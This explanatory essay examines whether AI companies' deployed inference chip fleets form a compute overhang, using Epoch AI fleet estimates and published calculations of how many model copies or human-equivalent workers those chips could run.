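# Deployed inference fleets as a compute overhang created by AI investment

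## What a compute overhang is and why deployed chips might be one

A compute overhang is computing power that already exists, or that someone could quickly buy, and that a new AI system could use at once. It matters for forecasting what happens when AI reaches the level of a human professional. If the first such system needs nearly every chip its maker can find, only one or a few copies can run at first, and the world has some time to adjust. If the maker already has far more chips than one copy needs, an enormous number of copies may start running in the same week.

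AI companies are buying millions of chips, many of them to answer customers' requests. Whether those chips are an overhang depends first on the difference between training a model and running it.

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, chips adjust the weights over and over while processing trillions of words, until the model predicts text well. Inference means running the finished model. The chips combine a user's request with the weights and produce the answer one token at a time (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of a word). *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how much text the world's chips could produce, describes two stages in each request. The chips process the whole prompt in parallel, then generate the output in sequence, reading the weights from memory again at each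 step. A single read can serve many users as easily as one user, so operators process hundreds of requests together on the same chips.

Training is the expensive part, but a company pays for it once. The trained model is a file that can be copied, so each further copy needs only chips to run on. To process one token, a model does roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each weight it uses. Training on one token takes about three times as many, because the chips also have to work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each weight. So training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much arithmetic as running the finished model over 30 trillion. If the training kept a cluster of chips busy for 100 days, the same cluster could afterwards process something like 300 billion tokens a day. These are invented round numbers, and generating text is slower than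 reading it because the chips have to fetch data from memory so often, but even a much less efficient cluster could run many copies.

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and runs on about 8. The commenter expected this gap to widen as models grow. Tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed to train it by about nine, because developers normally triple the training text too, but multiplies the compute needed to run it by only about three.

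Companies' use of computing power doesn't divide neatly into training and inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, with separate categories for serving customers and internal inference. Internal inference covers a company's own coding agents, its tests of new models, and the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so some inference is part of training. The paper's sample disclosure allocates 19% of computing power to customers and 64% to research on more capable models, but these figures only illustrate the format and don't measure any actual company. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates that the efficient split between training and inference is roughly even. A company's inference fleet is the set of chips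 it owns or rents to run models, mostly for customers.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A human-level model can do nearly all the cognitive work of a human professional. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years. Older writing used longer timescales. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the field's vocabulary, called a takeoff slow only if it lasted decades or centuries, according to the chapter notes in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020).

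### Where the phrase comes from

The LessWrong forum's index page *Computing Overhang* traces the idea to a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They imagined computers getting cheaper every year while the software for general intelligence stayed very hard to write. Whoever finally wrote it could run copies of it on the many cheap computers that already existed.

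In Bostrom's theory, the speed at which a system gets smarter equals the "optimization power" that people and machines apply to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance, because a project that has working software and cheap machines on the market can improve its system by buying more of them. *Superintelligence 27*, from the online reading group on his book, summarises his point for policy that faster hardware progress before machine intelligence arrives leads to a larger overhang and a quicker intelligence explosion afterwards.

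Later writers tend to borrow their definition from AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), which describes an overhang as a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time anyone has the software. Many powerful systems would then probably be running from the start. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

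The phrase later picked up other meanings. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a LessWrong post, recommends that people either define the term each time or stop using it. Its author had asked friends what it meant and got different answers. The most common was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The author thought this definition useless because a very small computer might be enough with good enough methods, so it rules out almost nothing. The post instead suggests that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That definition concerns the chips used to train a model, whereas AI Impacts' 2018 definition concerns the chips used to run one.

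One commenter on the post distinguished two kinds of overhang. In the first, which comes before human-level AI, someone finds the right algorithm before training runs have reached the largest affordable size. In the second, which comes after it, the first human-level system uses its chips badly, and AI-assisted research soon gets much more out of them. The same commenter attributed some of the confusion to people timing takeoff from different points. Bostrom started from the arrival of human-level AI, whereas the safety researcher Paul Christiano starts earlier. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog recalled that "overhang" had also been shorthand for inference being cheap, though that use had become less common.

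### Three kinds of overhang

Most of these meanings fall into three kinds, and a company might have a great deal of one and none of another.

An *investment overhang* is the sudden jump in computing power that becomes possible when companies have spent little on AI and the money arrives late. For example, a laboratory whose largest training run cost $10 million might learn that a $10 billion run would produce a human-level model, and raise the money within a year. Something like this existed in 2022. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were then making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown about a thousandfold.

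A *software overhang* is the gain that better software could get from existing chips. For example, the first human-level model might need a thousand chips per copy, and an improved version six months later might need only ten. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers the extreme case in which the stock of hardware stops growing and AI systems doing AI research still speed up progress through software alone.

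A *deployment overhang* is the number of copies of a new model that chips already installed could run on the day it is finished. For example, a company finishes a human-level model on Monday, and by Friday the chips that had been running last year's chatbot are running copies of the new one. This is the closest of the three to what Muehlhauser, Salamon and Bostrom had in mind, but their spare machines had accumulated for reasons unrelated to AI. Companies bought the chips in an inference fleet for AI and are already using them.

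(The phrase also has an unrelated use. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent, a "deployment overhang" is the gap between the independence that models could handle and the independence that users give them. No chips come into it.)

### Two readings of the same spending

On the slow-takeoff reading, heavy spending before human-level AI keeps the transition gradual because it uses up the investment overhang. A company that has never spent more than $10 million on a model can quickly spend a thousand times more, but one already spending $10 billion cannot, since that would take $10 trillion. The idea is nearly as old as Bostrom's book. In *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's discussion of his takeoff chapter, one participant found it odd that a project close to human-level AI would not already be using a lot of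 hardware, if hardware was cheap and helped. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about money. It argues that Bostrom's scenario requires researchers with a promising system to leave available machines unused for years, then scale up all at once just when the system no longer needs much work. Investors also have reason to increase spending in steps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects them to put in some money, release a product and look at the returns before deciding on the next round. If spending rises this way, each model is a moderate improvement on the last, the best models always use a sizable share of the available chips, and people have time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a version of this argument in 2023 as a reason to move quickly.

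On the fast-takeoff view, the same spending builds the overhang. Every chip bought to serve today's model will still be there when a much better one is ready, and changing what a chip runs takes far less time than building a data centre. The more customers a company has by then, the more copies of the new model it can run. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), which adopts the AI Impacts definition, claims that the training hardware alone could run millions of copies of a human-level language model at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also counted the serving chips in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness. He expected companies to have tens of millions of GPUs by 2027, with inference fleets much larger than the training clusters, and asked what happens when they all run automated AI researchers, soon at ten or more times human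 speed. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against the slow-takeoff view that if building an AI takes more computing power than running it, the end of training frees a great deal of hardware, which can then run many fast-thinking AIs.

The two readings disagree less than they seem to, because they are about different quantities. A fleet's output depends on how many chips it has and how much useful work each chip does. Early spending makes the number of chips grow more smoothly. The fast reading is about a jump in useful work per chip, which raises total output more when the fleet is already large.

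### What the fast reading needs

Three quantities fix the number of copies a company could run on the day a new model is ready:

copies = (chips in the fleet × share of them that can switch) ÷ chips needed per copy

With made-up figures, if a fleet has a million chips, half of them can switch to running copies of an AI system, and each copy needs ten chips, the fleet can run 50,000 copies. An abrupt takeoff requires that number to be large, and also requires two further conditions to hold in the world the copies arrive in. The argument consists of the following claims.

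1. **The fleet is large.** Companies must have installed enough chips before the human-level model exists, and the chips must be ones that can run it.

2. **Each copy is cheap to run.** The wide gap between training and running costs makes this look safe, but it compares a model with itself. The first human-level model might use far more computing power per task than today's models do, and in that case AI Impacts' opposite scenario applies and powerful AI stays rare.

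3. **The fleet can switch quickly.** The chips have paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing about 3.4 times a year while demand for tokens grows roughly tenfold, so a company that wants its fleet for its own purposes may have to turn away a lot of business.

4. **The copies speed up progress.** A takeoff is a matter of AI getting better, so the copies have to do more than answer email faster. They have to improve AI itself, or something else that feeds back into it. A company could also spend the computing power in another way, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, by running fewer copies of a smarter model.

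5. **The decisive model arrives suddenly.** Suppose instead that models improve in small steps. Then on the day before the human-level model is ready, the fleet is already running something almost as good, and switching over adds little. The fast reading needs a step large enough for the new copies to do work that the old ones could not. If Anyone Builds It argues that intelligence has thresholds of this sort, and offers the passage from chimpanzee to human as the example: gradual while it was happening, very quick by the standards of evolution, and much too quick for the other animals to adapt.

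## Measuring the chips already installed

The fast-takeoff argument starts from the claim that AI companies already have a very large fleet of chips. Outsiders can only check this indirectly, because developers rarely disclose how many chips they use or which kinds. Researchers estimate the fleet's size from electrical power, cloud bills, chip sales and surveys of data centres, and see whether the estimates agree.

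Most of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, which measures every fleet in H100-equivalents (H100e) so that different makes of chip can be added together. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines a chip's H100e value as its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 of these per second, or half as many at 16-bit precision. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

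### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its computing capacity over several years, measured by electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2023 and three times as much, 0.6 GW, a year later. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was 1.9 GW.

An analyst can estimate how many chips a fleet has by dividing its power capacity by the watts needed per chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a server draws 1,275 watts for each H100 inside it, and other computing equipment adds roughly 14%, for a total of about 1,450 watts per chip. If OpenAI had used all of its 1.9 GW for H100s, it would have had about 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis but counts as 2.5 H100s, so an all-GB200 fleet would provide about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e) with the same power.

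OpenAI's actual fleet was a mix of older and newer chips, because the company mostly rents chips on contracts lasting several years and keeps the old ones as new ones arrive. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling about one quarter earlier, since chips take time to install. If installation takes longer than that, OpenAI has fewer of the newest chips and gets less computing power from each gigawatt. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. The median result is 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

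It is also unclear whether OpenAI's gigawatt figure covers only the power drawn by computing equipment or that of the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives the narrower meaning a 90% probability, partly because the wider one would leave OpenAI with just over a million H100e, which is hard to reconcile with what it spent. Analysts can also easily overcount chips by dividing a site's total power by the rating of one chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre usually draws about twice the combined power rating of its chips, so this method gives about twice the true number.

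### Checking against the bill

A second way to estimate the number of chips is to divide a company's yearly rate of cloud spending by the price of a chip-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year. Epoch AI used this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024. It put the spending rate at $3.58 billion a year and the price at $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e. Both inputs are partly guesses, because press reports give a total for the year, during which spending rose quickly, and large customers negotiate their prices in private.

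OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from this spending that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to its estimate of 1.74 million from electricity. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and electricity gives 384,000. The error ranges overlap, but a gap of about a third between two reasonable methods suggests that any single estimate could be off by a similar amount.

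Anthropic's power capacity is harder to estimate because the company has not published it. Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. This is a competitor's estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's spending. The memo gives Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but press reports put its 2025 cloud spending at $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI pays for Nvidia's. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* later reported a firmer figure from the prospectus, $7.3 billion of compute and infrastructure spending for 2025, which narrows the gap only a little.

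Counting the chips in known buildings helps measure how many are installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running at the end of 2025 at Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built to supply Anthropic. Those chips are equivalent to 470,000 H100s, about 40% of Epoch AI's total for Anthropic, which also rents chips elsewhere.

### The other large developers

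Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies with enormous fleets, and the difficulty is estimating each laboratory's share. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e of chips at the end of 2025 and had about 69% of them running, or 3.42 million H100e. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other, which averages to 46% and gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100e. Of these shares, Google has disclosed only the half that goes to its cloud business.

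For SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer (formerly xAI), Epoch AI could count chips almost directly, because most of them sit in two data centres in Memphis called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The main uncertainty was whether a second batch of 110,000 chips, which SpaceX was adding to Colossus 2 around the turn of the year, was running by 31 December. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some of them were.

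| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo, cloud spending, Project Rainier |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
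| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Chip counts at Colossus |

These figures count the chips a developer can use, whoever owns them. A count by owner would look very different. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of their hardware, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

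### The world's fleet, and what most of it does

Chip sales are the best evidence of how many chips are installed worldwide. Analysts estimate each model's price and share of sales, then use the revenue that Nvidia and other designers report to calculate the number of chips sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025.

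Fewer chips were running than had been sold, because a chip designer records a sale when it delivers the hardware, and the customer still has to assemble the servers and install them. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, then cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months. The stock grows so fast that even a short delay noticeably lowers the number of chips running. If chips take one quarter to go live, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and if they take two, about 12 million.

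The five developers' medians add up to a little over 6 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running chips if the total is 16 million, but 51% if slow installation lowers it to 12 million, which casts doubt on the claim that the five used less than half. However, slow installation would also shrink the fleets of DeepMind and Meta, because Epoch AI estimates those from chips their parents bought. Applying a two-quarter delay to them as well lowers the five developers' total to about 5.7 million, or 47% of 12 million. With slow installation, it is therefore still only somewhat more likely than not that they used less than half.

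Recommendation systems probably use much of the rest. Meta uses large models with the same general design as language models to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram, and some analysts estimated in 2025 that these models used 50–60% of its chips. Google runs similar systems for its advertising business and rents chips to outside customers. Smaller language-model companies, firms running freely downloadable models, and work on images, audio, biology and robotics use some of the remainder. This matters for the overhang because a developer that finishes a human-level model does not control most of these chips.

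Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own servers. Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips in those servers could increase OpenAI's fleet by up to 25%, but leaves them out of the 1.74 million because OpenAI probably couldn't reassign them.

### Research chips and serving chips

OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Half of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e is about 0.87 million for serving. Halving the ends of the interval gives a range of 0.63 million to 1.1 million. The true range is wider because the even split is based on a whole year's spending, and the split may have been different in December.

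Other companies divide their chips differently. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI had divided its fleet as Anthropic did in 2026, it would have had only about 0.47 million H100e for serving. But Anthropic's research share includes running Claude for its own staff, so more than 27% of its chips run models at any moment.

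Which fleet to count depends on what one thinks would happen when the model is ready:

- **OpenAI's serving chips, about 0.87 million H100e.** This is the right number if the company moves its customers' chips to the new model and leaves its research alone.
- **All of OpenAI's chips, about 1.74 million H100e.** This fits a company that puts everything into running copies. It would have to stop training and experiments to do so, which is a strange choice if the copies are supposed to be doing AI research.
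- **The world's running chips, 12 to 16 million H100e.** This only makes sense if human-level models spread to nearly everyone who has chips, because several developers reach that level together or because the first one can rent or buy its way into other fleets.

The largest of these fleets is at least 14 times the size of the smallest, a bigger difference than all the uncertainty about watts and installation delays. Claims about the overhang that give a number of copies are therefore hard to compare unless they specify which fleet would run them.

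### How fast the fleets are growing

OpenAI's power capacity grew about 9.5-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew faster, about 17-fold, from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of it was growing.

Growth in the world's stock has probably slowed since then. At the start of 2026, Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October, Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power companies sell each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The first rate is for the stock and the second is for additions to it, but if additions keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in the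 stock will eventually settle at that rate too. Additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Even the slower rate is in line with forecasts that people thought aggressive when they appeared. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 alongside a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected growth of 2.25 times a year, to 100 million H100e worldwide by December 2027. At that rate, Epoch AI's figure of 20 million at the end of 2025 would reach 101 million two years later.

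The end-2025 figures are already out of date for individual companies. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold again, to roughly 7 million H100e by the end of the year.

The most detailed count from autumn 2026 is for Memphis. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* lists 780,000 chips operating at the two Colossus sites in September. At Epoch AI's rating of 2.5 H100e for each of the newer chips, the two sites total about 1.7 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier. SpaceXAI can't use all of them, because SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter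 alone, more than the Memphis total.

Announced deals need more care because they describe capacity that doesn't exist yet. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI contracted in November for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. These chips add nothing to the fleet until the supplier installs them, and because they aren't Nvidia chips, the watts-per-chip figures that worked for 2025 won't convert their megawatts into a chip count.

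### Paper ratings and real work

The H100e rating is based on a chip's peak speed, which the chip reaches only if data arrives from memory fast enough. In long conversations, data often arrives too slowly. A fleet's H100e total also doesn't measure how busy the chips are. Epoch AI counts a rented chip as in use even when it is idle.

Inference capacity can grow much faster than peak computing power for the kind of work a human-level model would do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Their peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times, but their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, as measured by an index that Epoch AI designed for agents working through long tasks. In the test case, each request carries about 262,000 tokens of earlier context that the chips have already processed, plus about 1,000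 new ones. Memory and the connections between chips limit this work more than arithmetic does.

On this index, one GB300 (a later version of the GB200) can do as much as eight H200s, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In H100e it counts for only about 2.5 H200s. A fleet with many new chips can therefore run perhaps three times as many agents as one would estimate from its H100e figure. The new chips supplied most of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025. But the index is a model of what the hardware could do, and when Epoch AI tested it on Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects a smaller gain, about 2.2 times, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Rubin system.

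## Converting chips into human-equivalent workers

OpenAI had about 0.87 million H100e serving customers at the end of 2025. The size of the resulting overhang depends on how many people's worth of work those chips could do. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's full-time work on tasks the AI can do. No AI system can yet do everything a professional does, so a count based on today's models covers only the work they can already do. Treating that count as an estimate of the overhang requires assuming that a human-level model would need about as much compute to run.

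Most published estimates use some version of this formula:

workers = usable FLOP/s ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per worker)

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number done each second. The computing power one worker needs is the FLOP used per token multiplied by the tokens needed per second. For example, if a model uses 500 billion FLOP per token and a worker needs ten tokens a second, each worker takes 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A fleet delivering 10^18 usable FLOP/s could then run 200,000 workers.

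### The terms of the formula

Usable FLOP/s is the fleet's peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. Utilisation is often low because chips can't read data from memory fast enough to keep their arithmetic units busy. An H100 reads only about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second, so at its 8-bit peak it can do more than 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating a token for one user takes about two operations per weight, and an 8-bit weight is one byte. To keep the chip fully busy, each read of the weights would therefore have to serve about 300 users.

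Operators do group users together in this way, but the chips store separate intermediate results, called the KV cache, for each conversation so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations fill the chips' fast memory with this cache, and operators then have to move some of it to slower memory. In its estimate of OpenAI's workforce, Epoch AI assumed that serving chips reach only 5–30% of their peak.

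FLOP per token is roughly twice the number of active parameters (weights). Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, so a model with a trillion weights may need as little computation per token as an ordinary model with a hundred billion. OpenAI doesn't publish these numbers. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in autumn 2025, had 50–300 billion active parameters, which means 100–600 billion FLOP per token.

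Tokens per second per worker is how fast an AI has to produce tokens to keep up with one person. This is the hardest term to estimate, because people don't think in tokens. Researchers either start from how many words a person thinks, reads or writes in a minute, or count how many tokens a model uses on a job that takes a person an hour.

An estimate that starts from the human figure also has to account for how much progress an AI makes per token compared with a person. If a model needs ten tokens to make the progress a person makes in one, its capability per token is 0.1, and the number of workers falls to a tenth. Capability per token therefore belongs in the numerator of the formula. Putting it in the denominator, next to FLOP per token, is an easy mistake that would multiply the number of workers by ten instead.

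The formula measures total work, which can come from a few fast copies or many slow ones. Ten million copies thinking at human speed do as much as 100,000 copies thinking a hundred times faster. In practice, a company that wants very fast copies gets less work out of the same chips, because running more agents at once raises total output but slows each one down. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of AI agents fixing problems in public software projects and finds how many agents a set of chips can serve at once with a speed target of 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second per agent.

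The test also shows that peak speed can be a poor guide to how many agents a system can run. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 system. Yet by the previous section's figures, the closely related GB200 has only about 1.7 times the peak computing power per watt of an H100, and the H200 is no faster than the H100 at its peak. Some of the gap probably comes from tuning. NVIDIA configured the GB300 entry itself, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and says that those results may have more room to improve. Counts of agents per megawatt could eventually replace the first half of the formula, but they would not show how many tokens an agent needs to do a person's work.

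### Counting copies from the training cluster

Developers rarely say how many chips they use to serve customers, so the early estimates used the number of chips that had trained the model. The best-known is a four-step calculation by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in a footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*.

1. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Davidson assumed that it took four months, or about 10 million seconds (115 days, to be more exact). The cluster must have done about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
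2. He assumed that OpenAI had followed the "Chinchilla" rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, three times as many as running the model. A model with N parameters therefore needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP to train. Setting this equal to 3 × 10^25 gives about 5 × 10^11 parameters.
3. At two FLOP per parameter, running such a model takes 10^12 FLOP per token, so the cluster could produce 3 million tokens a second.
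4. At ten tokens a second per copy, that is 300,000 copies.

The ten tokens a second come from Davidson's definition of expert-level AI, in which each token is as useful as a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. He didn't claim that GPT-4 met this definition. He also pointed out that the cluster wouldn't have enough memory to hold 300,000 sets of weights, but it wouldn't need to, since one set can work on many tasks at the same time and a "copy" in these estimates is one such task. The calculation overstates the cluster's output a little, because 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s is the speed it reached in training, and chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak when they generate text.

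The size of the model turns out not to matter directly. Under the Chinchilla rule, GPT-4 had 10^13 tokens of training text. Training on one token costs as much as generating three, so the training run was worth 3 × 10^13 generated tokens, and dividing by 10 million seconds gives the same 3 million tokens a second. In general:

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

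A bigger model takes more compute to run, but training it on the same text in the same time requires a proportionally bigger cluster, so the cluster can run the same number of copies. The number of copies rises only if developers use more training text, as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Under that rule, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train, and the cluster can run ten times as many copies. The number of copies therefore grows with the square root of training compute. Davidson used this scaling to predict that OpenAI would be able to run millions of copies of GPT-5 and tens of millions of GPT-6. If GPT-6 were as good at AI research as OpenAI's average researcher, he wrote, the company's research staff would grow about 100,000-fold.

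Two other assumptions about running costs give very different answers. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* noted that if developers add parameters without adding training text, training and running costs rise together and the number of copies stays the same. Leopold Aschenbrenner instead argued in *Situational Awareness* that better software would keep the cost per token roughly flat while models improved, citing the fact that GPT-4 in 2024 cost customers less per token than GPT-3 had at release. On that assumption, the number of copies grows as fast as training compute.

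Starting from 300,000 copies of GPT-4, a model trained with 10,000 times as much compute could run:

- 300,000 copies if the cost per token grows as fast as training compute,
- 30 million if it grows with the square root,
- 3 billion if it stays flat.

Later evidence suggests that compute per token has stayed closer to flat. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many parameters as GPT-4, and therefore use about 10^13 FLOP per token. Epoch AI's later range of 100–600 billion FLOP per token is at least 17 times lower, and is below even Davidson's figure for GPT-4. This isn't a clean test of his assumption, because the model that OpenAI eventually called GPT-5 was evidently much smaller than the one he had in mind. A company that did train a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute might find it much more expensive to run.

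### Other published counts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a much larger count in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* takes its figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with brains. Karnofsky assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 FLOP to train, and need 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The compute used in training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. He expressed this as several hundred million copies running for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

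That figure is in copy-years, while Davidson's 300,000 is the number of copies running at once. If Karnofsky's system also trained for 10 million seconds, the cluster would have delivered 10^23 FLOP/s, enough to run a billion copies at once. Davidson's square-root rule gives only about 55 million for a training run of that size, because each copy would need 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 18 times what Karnofsky assumes. Karnofsky's count is thousands of times larger than Davidson's mostly because his training run is larger.

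A company that rents its training cluster has to pay again to run anything on it afterwards. If it spent its whole budget on training, it might not be able to afford to run many copies of the model. Karnofsky answered that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it worked.

The 2024 overhang post used measured speeds instead of FLOP counts. Meta had trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, its freely downloadable model, on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. One H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens a second with it. If each copy needs 40 tokens a second:

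24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million copies

(A reader pointed out that the post mixed up 30 and 40 tokens a second. At 30, the answer is 1.6 million.) At 2,000 tokens a second the chip does about 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 14% of its 8-bit peak, which is well within Epoch AI's range for utilisation. But Llama 3 70B is a small model, and if a human-level model took 10^12 FLOP per token, as Davidson assumed for GPT-4, the same cluster at the same utilisation could run only about 170,000 copies.

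The post assumes that the ratio of training compute to running compute would be similar for a human-level model and Llama 3, because a child takes in an amount of data not hugely different from Llama 3's training text. By the post's own figures, a person receives about 6 × 10^15 bits in 20 years, thirty times the roughly 2 × 10^14 bits Llama 3 trained on. If a human-level model needed thirty times as much data and the training time didn't change, the training cluster would have to be larger and could run thirty times as many copies. So if the post understates the difference in data, it also underestimates the overhang.

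The other estimates from 2024 were based on copies working at superhuman speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the chips used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it, which matched the cluster sizes he expected by about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. Multiplying these figures gives tens to hundreds of millions of human-equivalent workers, though he didn't show this calculation.

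Aschenbrenner expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, running at ten times human speed or more soon after. He put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute, so 100 million people would need about 170 million tokens a second. Ten million GPUs could supply this if each produced 17 tokens a second, less than a hundredth of what an H100 produces with Llama 3 70B. His estimate therefore depends much more on whether 100 tokens a minute from a model can replace a person than on the number of chips.

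His count also includes the chips that serve customers, which makes a big difference for a company like OpenAI. If OpenAI's serving chips ran at about 12% of their peak FLOP/s at the end of 2025, they delivered around 70 times the FLOP/s of Davidson's GPT-4 cluster. Counting only the training cluster therefore leaves out most of the compute a large AI company could use.

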